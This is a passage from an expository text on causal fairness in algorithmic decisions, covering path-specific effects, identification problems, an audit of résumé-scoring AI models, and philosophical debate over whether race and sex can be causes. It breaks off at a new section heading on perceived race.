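Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst judge individual variables. On what they call the sceptical view, any path from A to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, such as department choice at Berkeley. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, a variable closely tied to A that we think should not affect the decision, such as a name or home language. The choice of view therefore determines whether paths the analyst hasn't considered are treated as suspect or acceptable.

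"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" defines a predictor R as free of proxy discrimination if P(R | do(P = p)) is the same for every value p of the proxy P. Meeting this definition can require using the proxy. Suppose that living in a certain neighbourhood lowers people's credit scores by 20 points. A lender that drops the address from its inputs still relies on the lowered scores, and it needs the address to know which scores to raise by 20 points. Race may still affect the corrected score by other routes, which the benevolent view accepts.

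Nabi and Shpitser judge whole paths instead. They define discrimination as an effect of A along paths that we disallow, and they say the choice of these paths depends on the domain. A strength test may be reasonable for a construction job but not for an accounting job, although the path from sex through the test to the decision looks the same in both diagrams. In their main example, a construction agency may let sex affect hiring through a strength test, but not directly or through the number of children an applicant has.

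The path-specific effect generalises the direct effect. Every variable responds as if A had its new value along the chosen paths and its old value along all others. To remove a forbidden effect from a predictor, Nabi and Shpitser look for the probability distribution closest to the real one in which that effect is zero or nearly zero. They call this a "fair world" and make all predictions as if applicants came from it.

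They tried this on the Florida COMPAS records, letting race affect predictions of reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In the uncorrected model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Forcing that ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race from the inputs instead reduced it to 64.0%.

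A drawback of the method for individuals is that the predictor ignores the applicant's own value for any mediator on a forbidden path, because that mediator carries some of the unfair effect. The predictor averages instead over the values that people in the fair world would have. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects the applicant's value rather than ignoring it. It calls a decision fair to an individual if the decision would have been the same had A been different along the unfair paths only.

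Suppose the construction agency records the years each applicant has spent away from work to raise children. In its causal model, being a woman adds two such years on average, and each year away lowers the strength test score by 5 points. One applicant has been away for three years and scored 60. The correction removes the effect of sex on time away, so the agency evaluates her as if she had been away for one year and scored 70. Her corrected score still includes any direct effect of sex on strength, because the agency permits that path. It also still reflects everything particular to her, such as the year away that her sex does not explain.

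Chiappa and Gillam compared the two methods on American census records. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 without using the effect of sex, either directly or through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint cut accuracy from 82% to 72%. The correction reached about 80% partway through training but fell to 74% with more training, roughly what a program would achieve by giving everyone the same answer. The drop coincided with a penalty meant to keep information about sex out of the part of the model that represents the individual. Without such a penalty, a wrong equation for a mediator leaves some of the effect of sex in what looks like individual variation, and the correction does not remove it.

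### The standard fairness model

Few analysts can draw every causal arrow among dozens of variables. The standard fairness model, a template from Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), requires the analyst only to sort the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators that the attribute may influence, and background variables, such as age, that the attribute does not influence but may be associated with. The analyst need not know how the variables within a group affect one another.

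The template divides an observed gap into a direct effect, an indirect effect through all the mediators together, and a spurious part due to the background variables. For example, if one ethnic group is younger on average and young people default more often, some of the gap in default rates is due to age and is not an effect of ethnicity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proves that one can calculate all three parts from ordinary records if the template's assumptions hold. One assumption is that no hidden variable influences both the mediators and the outcome.

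In the same paper, the user then specifies which parts count as business necessity, a term from American employment law for criteria an employer may use because the job requires them. A necessary part must have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome, and any other part must have no effect on the prediction. This in effect applies Beigang's proposal to one part of the gap at a time. If nothing is necessary, the rule leads to a causal version of demographic parity, and if everything is, it leads to predictive parity. The conflict between those two criteria therefore becomes a disagreement about what counts as necessary.

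*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a distinction between weak and strong business necessity for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% chance of repaying a loan and everyone in another has a 49% chance. A lender that approves anyone above 50% accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so a 2-point gap in repayment chances becomes a 100-point gap in approval rates. Weak business necessity allows a path to transmit the 2-point gap but not the amplification from the cutoff, while strong business necessity allows both.

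The template treats all the mediators together, so it cannot distinguish a mediator we accept, such as driving ability, from one we do not, such as employment that depends on prejudice. Separating them requires path-specific effects, which are harder to obtain from data.

### When the data cannot separate the routes

A causal effect is identified if we can calculate it from the available data and the stated assumptions. For the imaginary university, we assumed that nothing hidden influenced both department choice and admission. To put numbers on the earlier worry about preparation at Berkeley, suppose that only strong women apply to department 1, while half of its male applicants are strong and half are weak. The department admits 80% of strong men, 40% of weak men and 60% of strong women. Its overall rate is 60% for both sexes, so the usual calculation finds no direct effect there, although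 a strong woman is 20 percentage points less likely to get in than an equally strong man. The calculation misses this difference because preparation influences both the mediator (department choice) and the outcome (admission), and the records do not include it.

In credit decisions, *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) lists inherited wealth, school quality, neighbourhood disinvestment and wage discrimination by employers as possible causes of this kind, since all can affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. The paper attributes about 77% of a racial gap in New York mortgage denials to financial mediators, using an alternative definition of the effects that is supposed to allow for such hidden causes. However, the proof assumes that applicants who happen to have a certain level of debt are refused as often as applicants would be if we assigned them that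 level. A hidden shared cause makes this assumption false, so the 77% figure is no more reliable than an ordinary estimate.

Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses when a hidden cause prevents a path-specific effect from being identified. The analyst can measure the hidden cause or a good substitute for it, calculate a range for the effect instead of a single number, or constrain a larger set of paths whose combined effect is identified. The last works only if all the effects in the set have the same sign, since otherwise a helpful effect could offset a harmful one. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the diagram until the effect becomes identified, calling this "redefining success".

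Some path-specific effects cannot be estimated from data even when we measure every variable. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that considers race and a test score. Race affects the schooling available to applicants. Schooling affects the score both by preparing students for college and by giving some of them coaching that helps only with the test. The college might reasonably want to permit the effect of race through preparation and forbid the effect through coaching.

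Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another attend good schools. Good schools provide both preparation and coaching, and students pass the test only if they have both, so the pass rates are also 40% and 60%. To isolate the coaching route, we ask how many people in the first group would pass if they kept their own preparation but had the coaching they would have received as members of the second. Only those who would attend a good school in either case would pass.

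We can't tell from any record how many people that is. If nobody would lose a place at a good school by belonging to the second group, the number includes everyone in the 40%, and the coaching route has no effect. If the people who would attend a good school as members of one group are exactly those who would not as members of the other, the number is zero, and the effect is −40 points. The first assumption is far more plausible, but both fit the data. We could not settle this by experiment either, because each person attends school as a member of only one group.

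Schooling is a "recanting witness" here because the calculation needs it to take the value it would have under one race on the coaching path and the value it would have under the other race on the preparation path. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) compares such a variable to a witness who makes one statement and then retracts it in favour of another. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed that, if there are no hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identified exactly when there is no recanting witness.

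The problem first drew attention in medicine. *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014) studies how much of the difference in HIV drugs' results arises because patients take some drugs less reliably than others. A toxic drug can harm patients directly and also discourage them from taking it, so toxicity is a recanting witness, and measuring it does not solve the problem.

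The effects that remain identified can still be useful. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) explains that, with a recanting witness and one further mediator, an analyst can calculate the direct effect, the effect through the further mediator alone, and the combined effect of the two routes through the witness, but not the separate effects of those two routes. The college could therefore permit or forbid everything that passes through schooling, but it could not use the data to separate preparation from coaching, which is where many people would want to draw the line.

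Recent work has made the identified effects easier to estimate without removing this limit. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives four ways to estimate the effect that avoids the witness when hidden common causes are also present. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) addresses the case where the witness itself is unmeasured.

In some applications, the order of the mediators is clear enough to estimate a path-specific effect. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, and doctors may therefore give those patients too little help with breathing. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, used two large sets of intensive-care records to separate the effect of race through oxygen readings from its effect through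 other measurements. The effect through oxygen readings was small for whether patients received invasive ventilation but larger for how long they stayed on it. This effect is identified only if the other measurements influence the oxygen readings and not the reverse, or if neither influences the other.

All of these are average effects, which can again hide large effects on individuals. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, give an example in which half the population loses by the direct path and gains by the indirect one, while the other half does the reverse. Every average effect is zero and nobody is worse off overall, yet each path alone harms half the people. They also show that even a randomised trial can give only a range for the share of people a particular path harms. Chiappa and Gillam's definition, which requires fairness to each individual along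 each path, therefore depends on assumptions that no trial can confirm.

### An audit of résumé screeners

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) used path-specific effects to audit AI models that score job applicants. They created 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took realistic combinations of sex, race, age, state and education from American census data, added years of experience from a long-running household survey and names from official statistics, then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

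Yu and colleagues tested four models on each combination of five occupations, two attributes (sex and race) and three formats (text, image, and image with a photo), for a total of 120 evaluation cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and a small version of Llama, scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. None of them was among the strongest models of 2026.

They divided the indirect effect into two routes. The qualification route runs through education and experience, which they treated as business necessity. The proxy route runs through name and state of residence, which they compared to redlining, the practice of refusing services to people in certain neighbourhoods. Because qualifications and proxies may influence each other, the result depends on which one the analyst changes first, so they calculated each effect in both orders and averaged the results.

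| Pattern | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Direct effect, though the résumé does not state the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The counts add up to 120 only by coincidence, because some cases show more than one pattern and others show none. Yu and colleagues conclude that removing demographic information from résumés does not prevent discrimination, and that auditing only total effects would miss the six cases in which effects cancel out.

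The 49 direct effects are hard to understand. Those cases had no photo, and the rules that produced each résumé used only the listed variables. If we hold an applicant's age, name, state, education and experience fixed, changing their sex changes nothing systematic in the résumé, so the model has nothing to respond to. Yu and colleagues suggest that models infer the attribute from details such as names and education. But by their definitions, an effect through a name belongs to the proxy route, and an effect through education belongs to the qualification route.

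A likelier explanation is how they measured the mediators. To keep the estimates stable, they sorted first names into broad categories (such as typically male, typically female and neutral), states into four regions, and seven education levels into three. Holding a category fixed still lets the details within it vary. Suppose a model gives 70 points for a bachelor's degree and 60 for a two-year associate's degree, both of which count as medium education. If 60% of the women in that category and 40% of the men have bachelor's degrees, and the rest have associate's degrees, the women average 66 points and the men 64. The analysis would report a direct effect of 2 points in favour of women, although the model used only the degree.

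The same error could make the direct and indirect effects appear to cancel. The total effect is the same however it is divided, so any error in the direct effect produces an equal and opposite error in the indirect effect. One of the six cancelling cases closely fits this pattern. When a small Mistral model scored text résumés for construction labourers, the total effect of sex was close to zero, but the estimated direct effect favoured women by 2.4 points and the estimated effect through name and state favoured men by the same amount.

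The models may still have been unfair, since a model could well react to names. The results with photos are easier to accept, because a photo lets the model see an applicant's sex without going through the listed mediators. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. But the 49 and the 6 should not count as established until someone has run the audit on models with a known bias along a known route, a test that Yu and colleagues propose as future work.

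In any path-specific analysis, a "direct" effect is whatever effect the listed mediators don't capture. Nabi and Shpitser estimated that race had a direct effect in Northpointe's COMPAS tool, multiplying the odds of a prediction of reoffending by 2.1, even though the tool does not use race as an input. Their only mediator was prior convictions, but the tool also considers family history and social status, so some of the effect they call direct may have passed through those factors.

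### Who decides which routes are permitted

Suppose the imaginary university has adopted its 16-point advantage for women. If the effect of sex through department choice is acceptable, the university is discriminating against men by 16 points. If that effect is unacceptable, perhaps because schools steer girls away from certain subjects, both routes count and their effects cancel, so the policy is fair on average. The data and the diagram are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on a separate judgement about whether the route through department choice is acceptable.

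Authors in this field often judge in passing which routes are fair. Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of sex through department choice at Berkeley is "not unfair", and Nabi and Shpitser assume "for illustration" that prior convictions are a fair route. Anyone who thinks the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct would reject that assumption, and with it the claim that the corrected predictor is fair.

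American employment law has its own procedure for such judgements. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret this as a ban on direct effects. Title VII also covers disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group. A worker typically begins by showing a gap, often using the rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should be below four-fifths of another's. An employer that hired 32% of women and 48% of men would fail that test, since 32 is two-thirds of 48. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

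Yu and colleagues treat this defence as a question about causal routes, which captures much of it. But under the law, the employer must prove that a criterion is necessary for the particular job, whereas they classify education as necessary for all five occupations, including construction labour. They do say that this is only one possible classification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, the Supreme Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement because the company had not shown that it measured ability to do the work. Even when a criterion is necessary, a worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, and sorting routes into permitted and forbidden doesn't address whether such an alternative exists.

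In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers kept their right to sue. But they could count on less help from the government, even though the legal definition of business necessity had not changed.

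Defenders of path-specific fairness accept that the method does not determine which routes are permitted. According to *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), choosing the restrictions will generally require input from policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that causal diagrams give these people and engineers a common language. On this view, every fairness measure contains a moral judgement, and a path-specific measure at least makes that judgement explicit, so others can dispute it.

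Lily Hu's essay *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) questions whether the causal part of the method then contributes anything. We conclude that we chose the right routes if the results match our moral views, and we change the routes if they don't. Hu argues that in both cases we derive the diagram from our judgement about the outcome.

It seems we can sometimes judge which routes are fair without first deciding what outcome would be fair. We may be confident that strength tests are fair for construction workers and that penalties for having children are not, without having any view about what share of women the agency should hire. We can then use the diagram to learn how much of the hiring gap comes from each. The diagram also helps us separate disputes about whether sex affects department choice, which require data, from disputes about whether that effect is fair, which do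 not.

Hu's other argument is harder to answer. She imagines Jamal, a black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly black high school, and asks who his white counterpart would be. It could be Greg at the same school with the same 3.7, Greg at the same school with 3.9 to adjust for the racial gap in grades there, or Greg at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82 to adjust for the national gap. All the gaps are equally real, so the causal facts do not determine which Greg to use. Even people who agree that the route from race through schooling to grades is unfair still have to decide what it would mean for Jamal to have been white.

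## The objection that race and sex cannot be intervened on

Hu's question about Jamal arises for every causal definition discussed so far, because each depends on what would have happened if the protected attribute A had taken a different value. Critics doubt that such counterfactuals make sense when A is race or sex. Some say nobody can change a person's race or sex, so neither can be a cause. Others say "had this person been white" could describe many different changes with different results. The most radical critics say the supposed effects of race and sex are part of what race and sex are. People often conflate these objections, but they need different replies.

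### Whether a cause must be something we can change

Paul Holland's "Statistics and Causal Inference" (1986) defends a slogan he coined with Donald Rubin, "no causation without manipulation". On their approach, the effect of aspirin on a patient's headache is the difference between what would happen if she took it and what would happen if she did not. Only something that a person could either receive or not receive can have an effect in this sense, so race and sex cannot. Holland wrote, "An attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment" (quoted in Issa Kohler-Hausmann, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, 2019). He argued that anything that changed the attribute would turn the person into a different unit.

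A purely practical difficulty in intervening on race or sex would not matter much. Nobody can move the moon, but it causes the tides. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar groups with different habits, as Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, following the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Pearl holds that a cause requires only an intervention we can imagine, not one we can carry out. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour take the same side in their 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes". Kusner and colleagues cite that commentary and say that denying that race and sex can be causes is counterproductive. In their view, we can call unfairness real only because there is a plausible causal chain from race to the outcome, even if nobody could manipulate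 race in practice.

Holland's remark about units is harder to dismiss. A counterfactual is supposed to concern the same individual, but a white Jamal might have had different parents, and it is not obvious that he would still be Jamal. In a structural causal model, the counterfactual person is by definition whoever has the same background factors U. In the law school study, that meant a student with the same inferred knowledge. This definition is good enough for estimating an average effect. A woman who has smoked since the age of fifteen might also have become a very different person without cigarettes, and we still talk about what smoking did to her. But the definition is a less satisfying basis for promising fairness to Jamal himself, because the model contains almost nothing about who he is.

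### Many changes under one name

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) imagine Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 and cannot get a mortgage. One possible explanation is that the lender's program would have approved her if she had earned $60,000. Another is that it would have approved her if she had not been Latina.

The second explanation is much harder to check. Suppose the program considers only income and requires $60,000. If Nora's file had simply listed her as white, the program would still have refused her. If employers had seen her as white throughout her career, she might now earn $48,000, which is still too little. If she had grown up in a white family in a district with better schools, she might earn $62,000 and get the mortgage. So whether the explanation is true depends on which change we mean.

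The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman who, like him, was attracted to men. She would have kept her job, so they concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman who, like him, was attracted to people of her own sex. She would also have been fired, so they concluded that the firing was not sex discrimination. Mossé and colleagues use the case to show that someone has to decide which other attributes should change along with the protected one, and that this is partly a moral decision.

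In *Causal Agnosticism About Race* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Tolbert argues that race is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Researchers used to study how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but the total is the sum of two kinds, one of which raises the risk while the other lowers it, so raising someone's total by 20 points has no single effect. Similarly, the category "black" in American income data combines recent Nigerian immigrants, many of them highly educated, with the descendants of enslaved people. Tolbert concludes that it is reasonable to withhold judgement about whether race has effects.

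Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is a "notational shortcut" for several more specific interventions, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. This answers the complaint that race is too vague to be a cause, since we can replace it with a list of changes, but their law school model does not include such a list. Its single number for the effect of race on grades combines every difference between the groups of students in the proportions found in the survey, and the right proportions for Jamal may be quite different.

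If we instead required the prediction to stay the same under every version of the change, Nora's lender would have to ignore any difference in income that family or schooling could produce, among white applicants as well as Latino ones. The lender would then have little left to base a decision on.

Kasirzadeh and Smart attribute the problem to the meaning of counterfactuals in general. On a standard account by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when Y happens in the possible worlds that contain X and are otherwise most similar to ours. But similarity is vague. Most people would agree that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and the mechanism failed seems far more similar to ours than a world devastated by nuclear war. Lewis proposed rules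 for ranking worlds by similarity, the first of which is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, but it is unclear how these rules would apply to social categories.

Pearl answers that people experience the same world and share a mental model of its causes, so they largely agree about which worlds are similar. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people in different social positions form different models. The judges in *Bostock* disagreed about which worlds were similar, although they were considering the same employer and the same dismissal.

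Kasirzadeh and Smart also distinguish three positions that designers of fair algorithms might take on what race is. Biological essentialists believe that races are natural groups with inherited bodily traits. Sceptics believe there are no races. Constructivists believe that historical events and political power created racial categories, but that these categories are real and worth keeping for fighting injustice. A sceptic cannot use counterfactual fairness, because there is no race to set to a new value. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that constructivism does not fit it either, because its categories make sense only as part of the fight against injustice. That may leave only the biological view, which they consider scientifically outdated.

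This seems too quick. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a 2022 conference paper, argues that on many constructionist views we can coherently imagine an individual having a different race without relying on biology. If race depends on how a society classifies people, then someone who counts as white in one country and black in another changes race by moving. A person could not change race this way if race were biological. Still, Kasirzadeh and Smart are right that designers should state what they take race to be, and what they are holding fixed, before they rely on a counterfactual about it.

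Even with a clear definition, the effect of race may be impossible to measure. If segregation kept every member of one group poor, there would be no rich members to observe, and nobody could use the data to separate the effect of race from that of poverty. Tolbert points out that this problem gets worse the more thoroughly race organises a society. It matters most for direct effects, which require comparing people of different races at the same income. For the total effect, one can reply that the poverty race causes should be counted, so there is no reason to hold it fixed. Tolbert answers that poverty is more than a result of race, because keeping a group poor is one way a society creates and maintains races. If that is right, an arrow from race to poverty leaves out poverty's part in creating race.

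### The constitutive objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that causal diagrams wrongly represent constitutive relations as causal ones. They would object even if we could change anyone's race or sex at will and had agreed exactly how to do it.

A causal relation holds between separate events, one after the other, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. A constitutive relation makes a thing what it is. August, for example, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere by definition, not a cause of it. The two relations are easy to confuse because both can answer a "why" question. If asked why John is Catholic, one could say that his parents brought him up in the Church, which is a cause, or that he goes to Mass and accepts the Church's teaching, which is what his being Catholic consists in.

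The distinction matters because structural causal models assume modularity, meaning that we can change one mechanism while the others stay the same. Every intervention relies on this assumption, as does separating direct from indirect effects, because we calculate each effect by changing one route and leaving the other unchanged.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show how this can go wrong. Suppose an employer treats Catholics differently, and an analyst draws a diagram containing "Catholic", belief in the Pope's infallibility, belief in the resurrection of Christ and attendance at Sunday Mass. It makes no sense to draw arrows from "Catholic" to the beliefs and practices, or the other way round, because we cannot say what being Catholic is apart from such things.

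Now suppose the analyst intervenes on worship, so that all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays. In a modular diagram, "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects, but in reality the religion would have changed, and the employer might treat its members differently.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals vary. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. An employer could easily meet someone like her. But they say the Pope remains "a Catholic-y thing" whatever Clara believes, so learning how employers treat her does not isolate the effect of Catholicism without the Pope.

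Philosophers had attacked modularity before, on different grounds. Nancy Cartwright described the flow of gas through a carburettor with four equations that depended on shared features of the device, so that no intervention could change one without changing the others. Pearl replied that we don't need to be able to make such a change, because we can suppose that one mechanism stops and calculate the result. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that this fails when the intervention turns the object into something else. Removing one hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, whose properties we cannot work out by treating it as water with a part missing.

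### Sex in the Berkeley diagram

Pearl drew a fuller diagram of Berkeley admissions than the one described earlier, in which sex also influences applicants' career objectives and aptitude is an unrecorded factor. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, the diagram assumes that sex is a separate bodily trait that would mean the same even if men and women had the same ambitions and applied to the same departments. They think this is false. In their view, part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject and that men apply to study it more often.

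Pearl measures discrimination by asking how the university would treat women if they applied to the same departments as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that sex would mean something different in a world where they did, so the answer is weak evidence about whether the real committees discriminated.

To show that a trait alone is not enough for discrimination, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, and it may breach her duty to judge applicants on academic grounds, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex. It would be if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. Attached earlobes would then have a social meaning, which would come from the same patterns that a causal diagram lists as separate effects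 of the trait.

Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument about race the year before. On her account, slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law created the American racial categories, and housing, schools and labour markets keep them in place. To isolate race "itself", a causal model has to reduce it to a sign, such as skin colour or a name. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. If race were only a sign, nothing in the description would explain the evaluation.

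Hu argues in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) that if discrimination were merely an irrational response to a surface trait, researchers should be as interested in whether employers prefer women called Katie to women called Claire as in whether they prefer Greg to Jamal.

This explains well why we care about race and sex more than earlobes. But it does not show that the patterns must be part of race or sex, because it would explain our concern equally well if they were effects of race or sex. Suppose attached earlobes were only a bodily trait, but schools, employers and landlords all treated people badly because of them. Each rejection would then add to many other disadvantages with the same cause, and we could reasonably consider it worse than a rejection based on one admissions officer's whim.

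The constitutive objection relies on a view that Mossé and colleagues call "thick" social constructionism. On this view, a person's race consists partly of social facts, such as housing, employment and how other people identify them. On a "thin" view, social history explains why race matters, but a person's race consists only of appearance and ancestry. The philosopher Sally Haslanger has offered a thick definition of gender, on which a woman is someone whom society systematically subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features taken as signs of a female role in reproduction. If this definition is correct, the claim that society subordinates women because they are women partly repeats it. On a thin view, the same claim is causal and could have been false, and a diagram such as Pearl's can represent it.

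### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still favor formal models. They admire Pearl for making researchers state their assumptions about causes, and they want researchers to do the same for constitutive relations. A constitutive diagram of sex might connect bodily features with upbringing, the public image of mathematics and the usual pattern of applications. Its lines would show what the category consists of, without implying that any part came first. Researchers would use it to ask how the meaning of being a woman would change if, say, people no longer thought of mathematics as male. We would still need a moral theory to judge which ways of acting on that meaning are wrong.

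The paper describes this kind of diagram but does not draw one for sex or race. It also gives no procedure for using a diagram to reach a verdict on a particular university, so someone auditing admissions records could not yet use this approach in place of Pearl's method. The approach could be more useful earlier, when someone has to judge whether department choice is an acceptable route, as path-specific fairness requires. People might judge differently if they saw the choice as part of how society defines women instead of as a free decision that happens to correlate with sex.

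### A separate model for the constituents

Mossé and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that race consists partly of social facts, but they still want to treat it as a cause. They therefore propose that a model should not include both race and its constituents.

They explain this with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was red or because it was crimson. A single model containing both colour and shade would violate modularity, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. But we can build one model of how shades affect pecking and another of how colours do, and each will be modular. An "alignment" translates between the two models by matching crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

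The translation is acceptable if it is causally consistent, meaning that we get the same answer whether we change the shade and then translate the result, or translate first and then change the colour. The translation is consistent here because the bird pecks at every shade of red and at no shade of blue.

For race, the lower-level model includes appearance, ancestry, name and education, while the higher-level model contains race and the outcome. The alignment between the two models represents what the analyst thinks race consists of. Race causes an outcome if changing race, by changing some of its constituents, changes the outcome. On this account, we should expect that race cannot be changed without changing its constituents, just as a crimson object cannot stop being red without ceasing to be crimson.

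One might object that employers' refusals are part of what it is to be black in America, so cause and outcome overlap. Mossé and colleagues reply that the decision under study has not yet been made, so it cannot already be part of the applicant's race. This is a good answer to the complaint that constitutive relations have no order in time. Past refusals can help make up a person's current social position, which can then cause another refusal.

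But the higher-level model may not be causally consistent. An employer would probably guess a different race if an applicant's name changed from Greg to Jamal, or if the university changed from Harvard to Howard, which is historically black. These two changes might affect the applicant's chances very differently. If so, race has the same problem as total cholesterol, because it has no single effect for the higher-level model to represent.

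Mossé and colleagues acknowledge this and relax the requirement so that the effects of the different constituents need only be close to one another. They say that whether race meets even this weaker standard is largely an empirical question, and that how close is close enough and how to combine effects that differ are partly moral choices. Their argument shows that race can be a cause even if it is a thick social construction, but it does not answer the ambiguity objection.

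### Which level an audit needs

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that we can change a feature of one person without changing the category. But they argue that causal diagrams are meant to describe general relations between categories, and that at this level the features are inseparable from the category. So whether the objection damages causal fairness depends on what an audit has to change.

In the imaginary university from the discussion of path-specific fairness, women would have a 48% chance of admission if they chose departments as men do. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each department receives 1,000 applications. Department 1 offers 600 places and department 2 offers 200. If all the women actually chose as men do, department 1 would have 1,400 applicants for its 600 places. With the number of places fixed, women's overall chance would be 40%, not 48%.

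But the direct effect is an average over changes to one applicant at a time, so it does not depend on what would happen if all the women changed. One woman applying to another department does not make mathematics any less male or change what it means to be a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism is about a much larger change, to a world where men and women apply to mathematics at the same rate.

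The distinction between levels does not resolve every difficulty. Mossé and colleagues describe a test in which a man and a woman attend job interviews with similar qualifications and answers, both wearing skirts and makeup. In one sense the test holds everything except gender fixed. But a skirt means something different on a man, so an employer who rejects him may be enforcing a rule about how men should dress. "Everything else equal" is therefore hard to interpret even when comparing only two individuals.

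The same could happen in admissions if a committee found it odd for a woman to apply to a mostly male department. The causal model can represent this because its equation for admission lets the effect of department differ between men and women. Mossé and colleagues warn that such an equation makes sense only if we can set sex and department separately. For individuals we can, since some women did apply to Berkeley's mostly male departments. But we can't tell from the equation whether the committee would be reacting to the woman's sex or to her choice of department. To decide that, we need a view about what sex discrimination is, and it would help to know what people take sex to mean.

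Social meanings become a more serious problem when a method changes a whole population. Nabi and Shpitser's "fair world", for example, removes the forbidden effects for all applicants at once. If those effects include differences in how much time men and women spend raising children, being a woman might mean something quite different in that world. A large enough policy could also change these meanings in reality, and equations fitted to old data would then no longer hold.

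Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time, but applying it to race raises a further difficulty. An admissions audit can change how a committee responds to an application without changing the applicant's past. Kusner and colleagues' law school model instead recalculates everything that race influences, including earlier grades, so it has to compare a student with someone who has lived a different life. The two are supposed to share the same background factors. But if race has shaped the student's schooling, friendships and ambitions, it is hard to say which of her characteristics are background factors and which are effects of race.

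Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's more recent work is closer to this narrower criticism than to a rejection of causal methods. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), they say that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided. But they argue that any such test depends on a sociological theory of what race is and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given what it is, and that researchers seldom state either.

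In an April 2026 talk, *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu described the remaining problem as a tension between two widely accepted ideas. A cause makes a difference when other things are equal, but most scholars now define race by social differences, which are what we would have to equalise. Hu hopes to resolve the tension without giving up causal research on race. An investigator auditing a single decision can make other things equal by keeping the rest of the application the same. It is much less clear what would have to stay the same if Jamal had lived his whole life as a white man.

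## Changing what the decision-maker perceives instead of the person

An employer reading a job application sees only signs of the applicant's race, such as a name. An experimenter can change the name without changing the applicant's race. Several researchers therefore argue that we can test for racial discrimination by experiment, with the employer as the subject and the sign of race as the treatment.

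### Perceived race as a treatment

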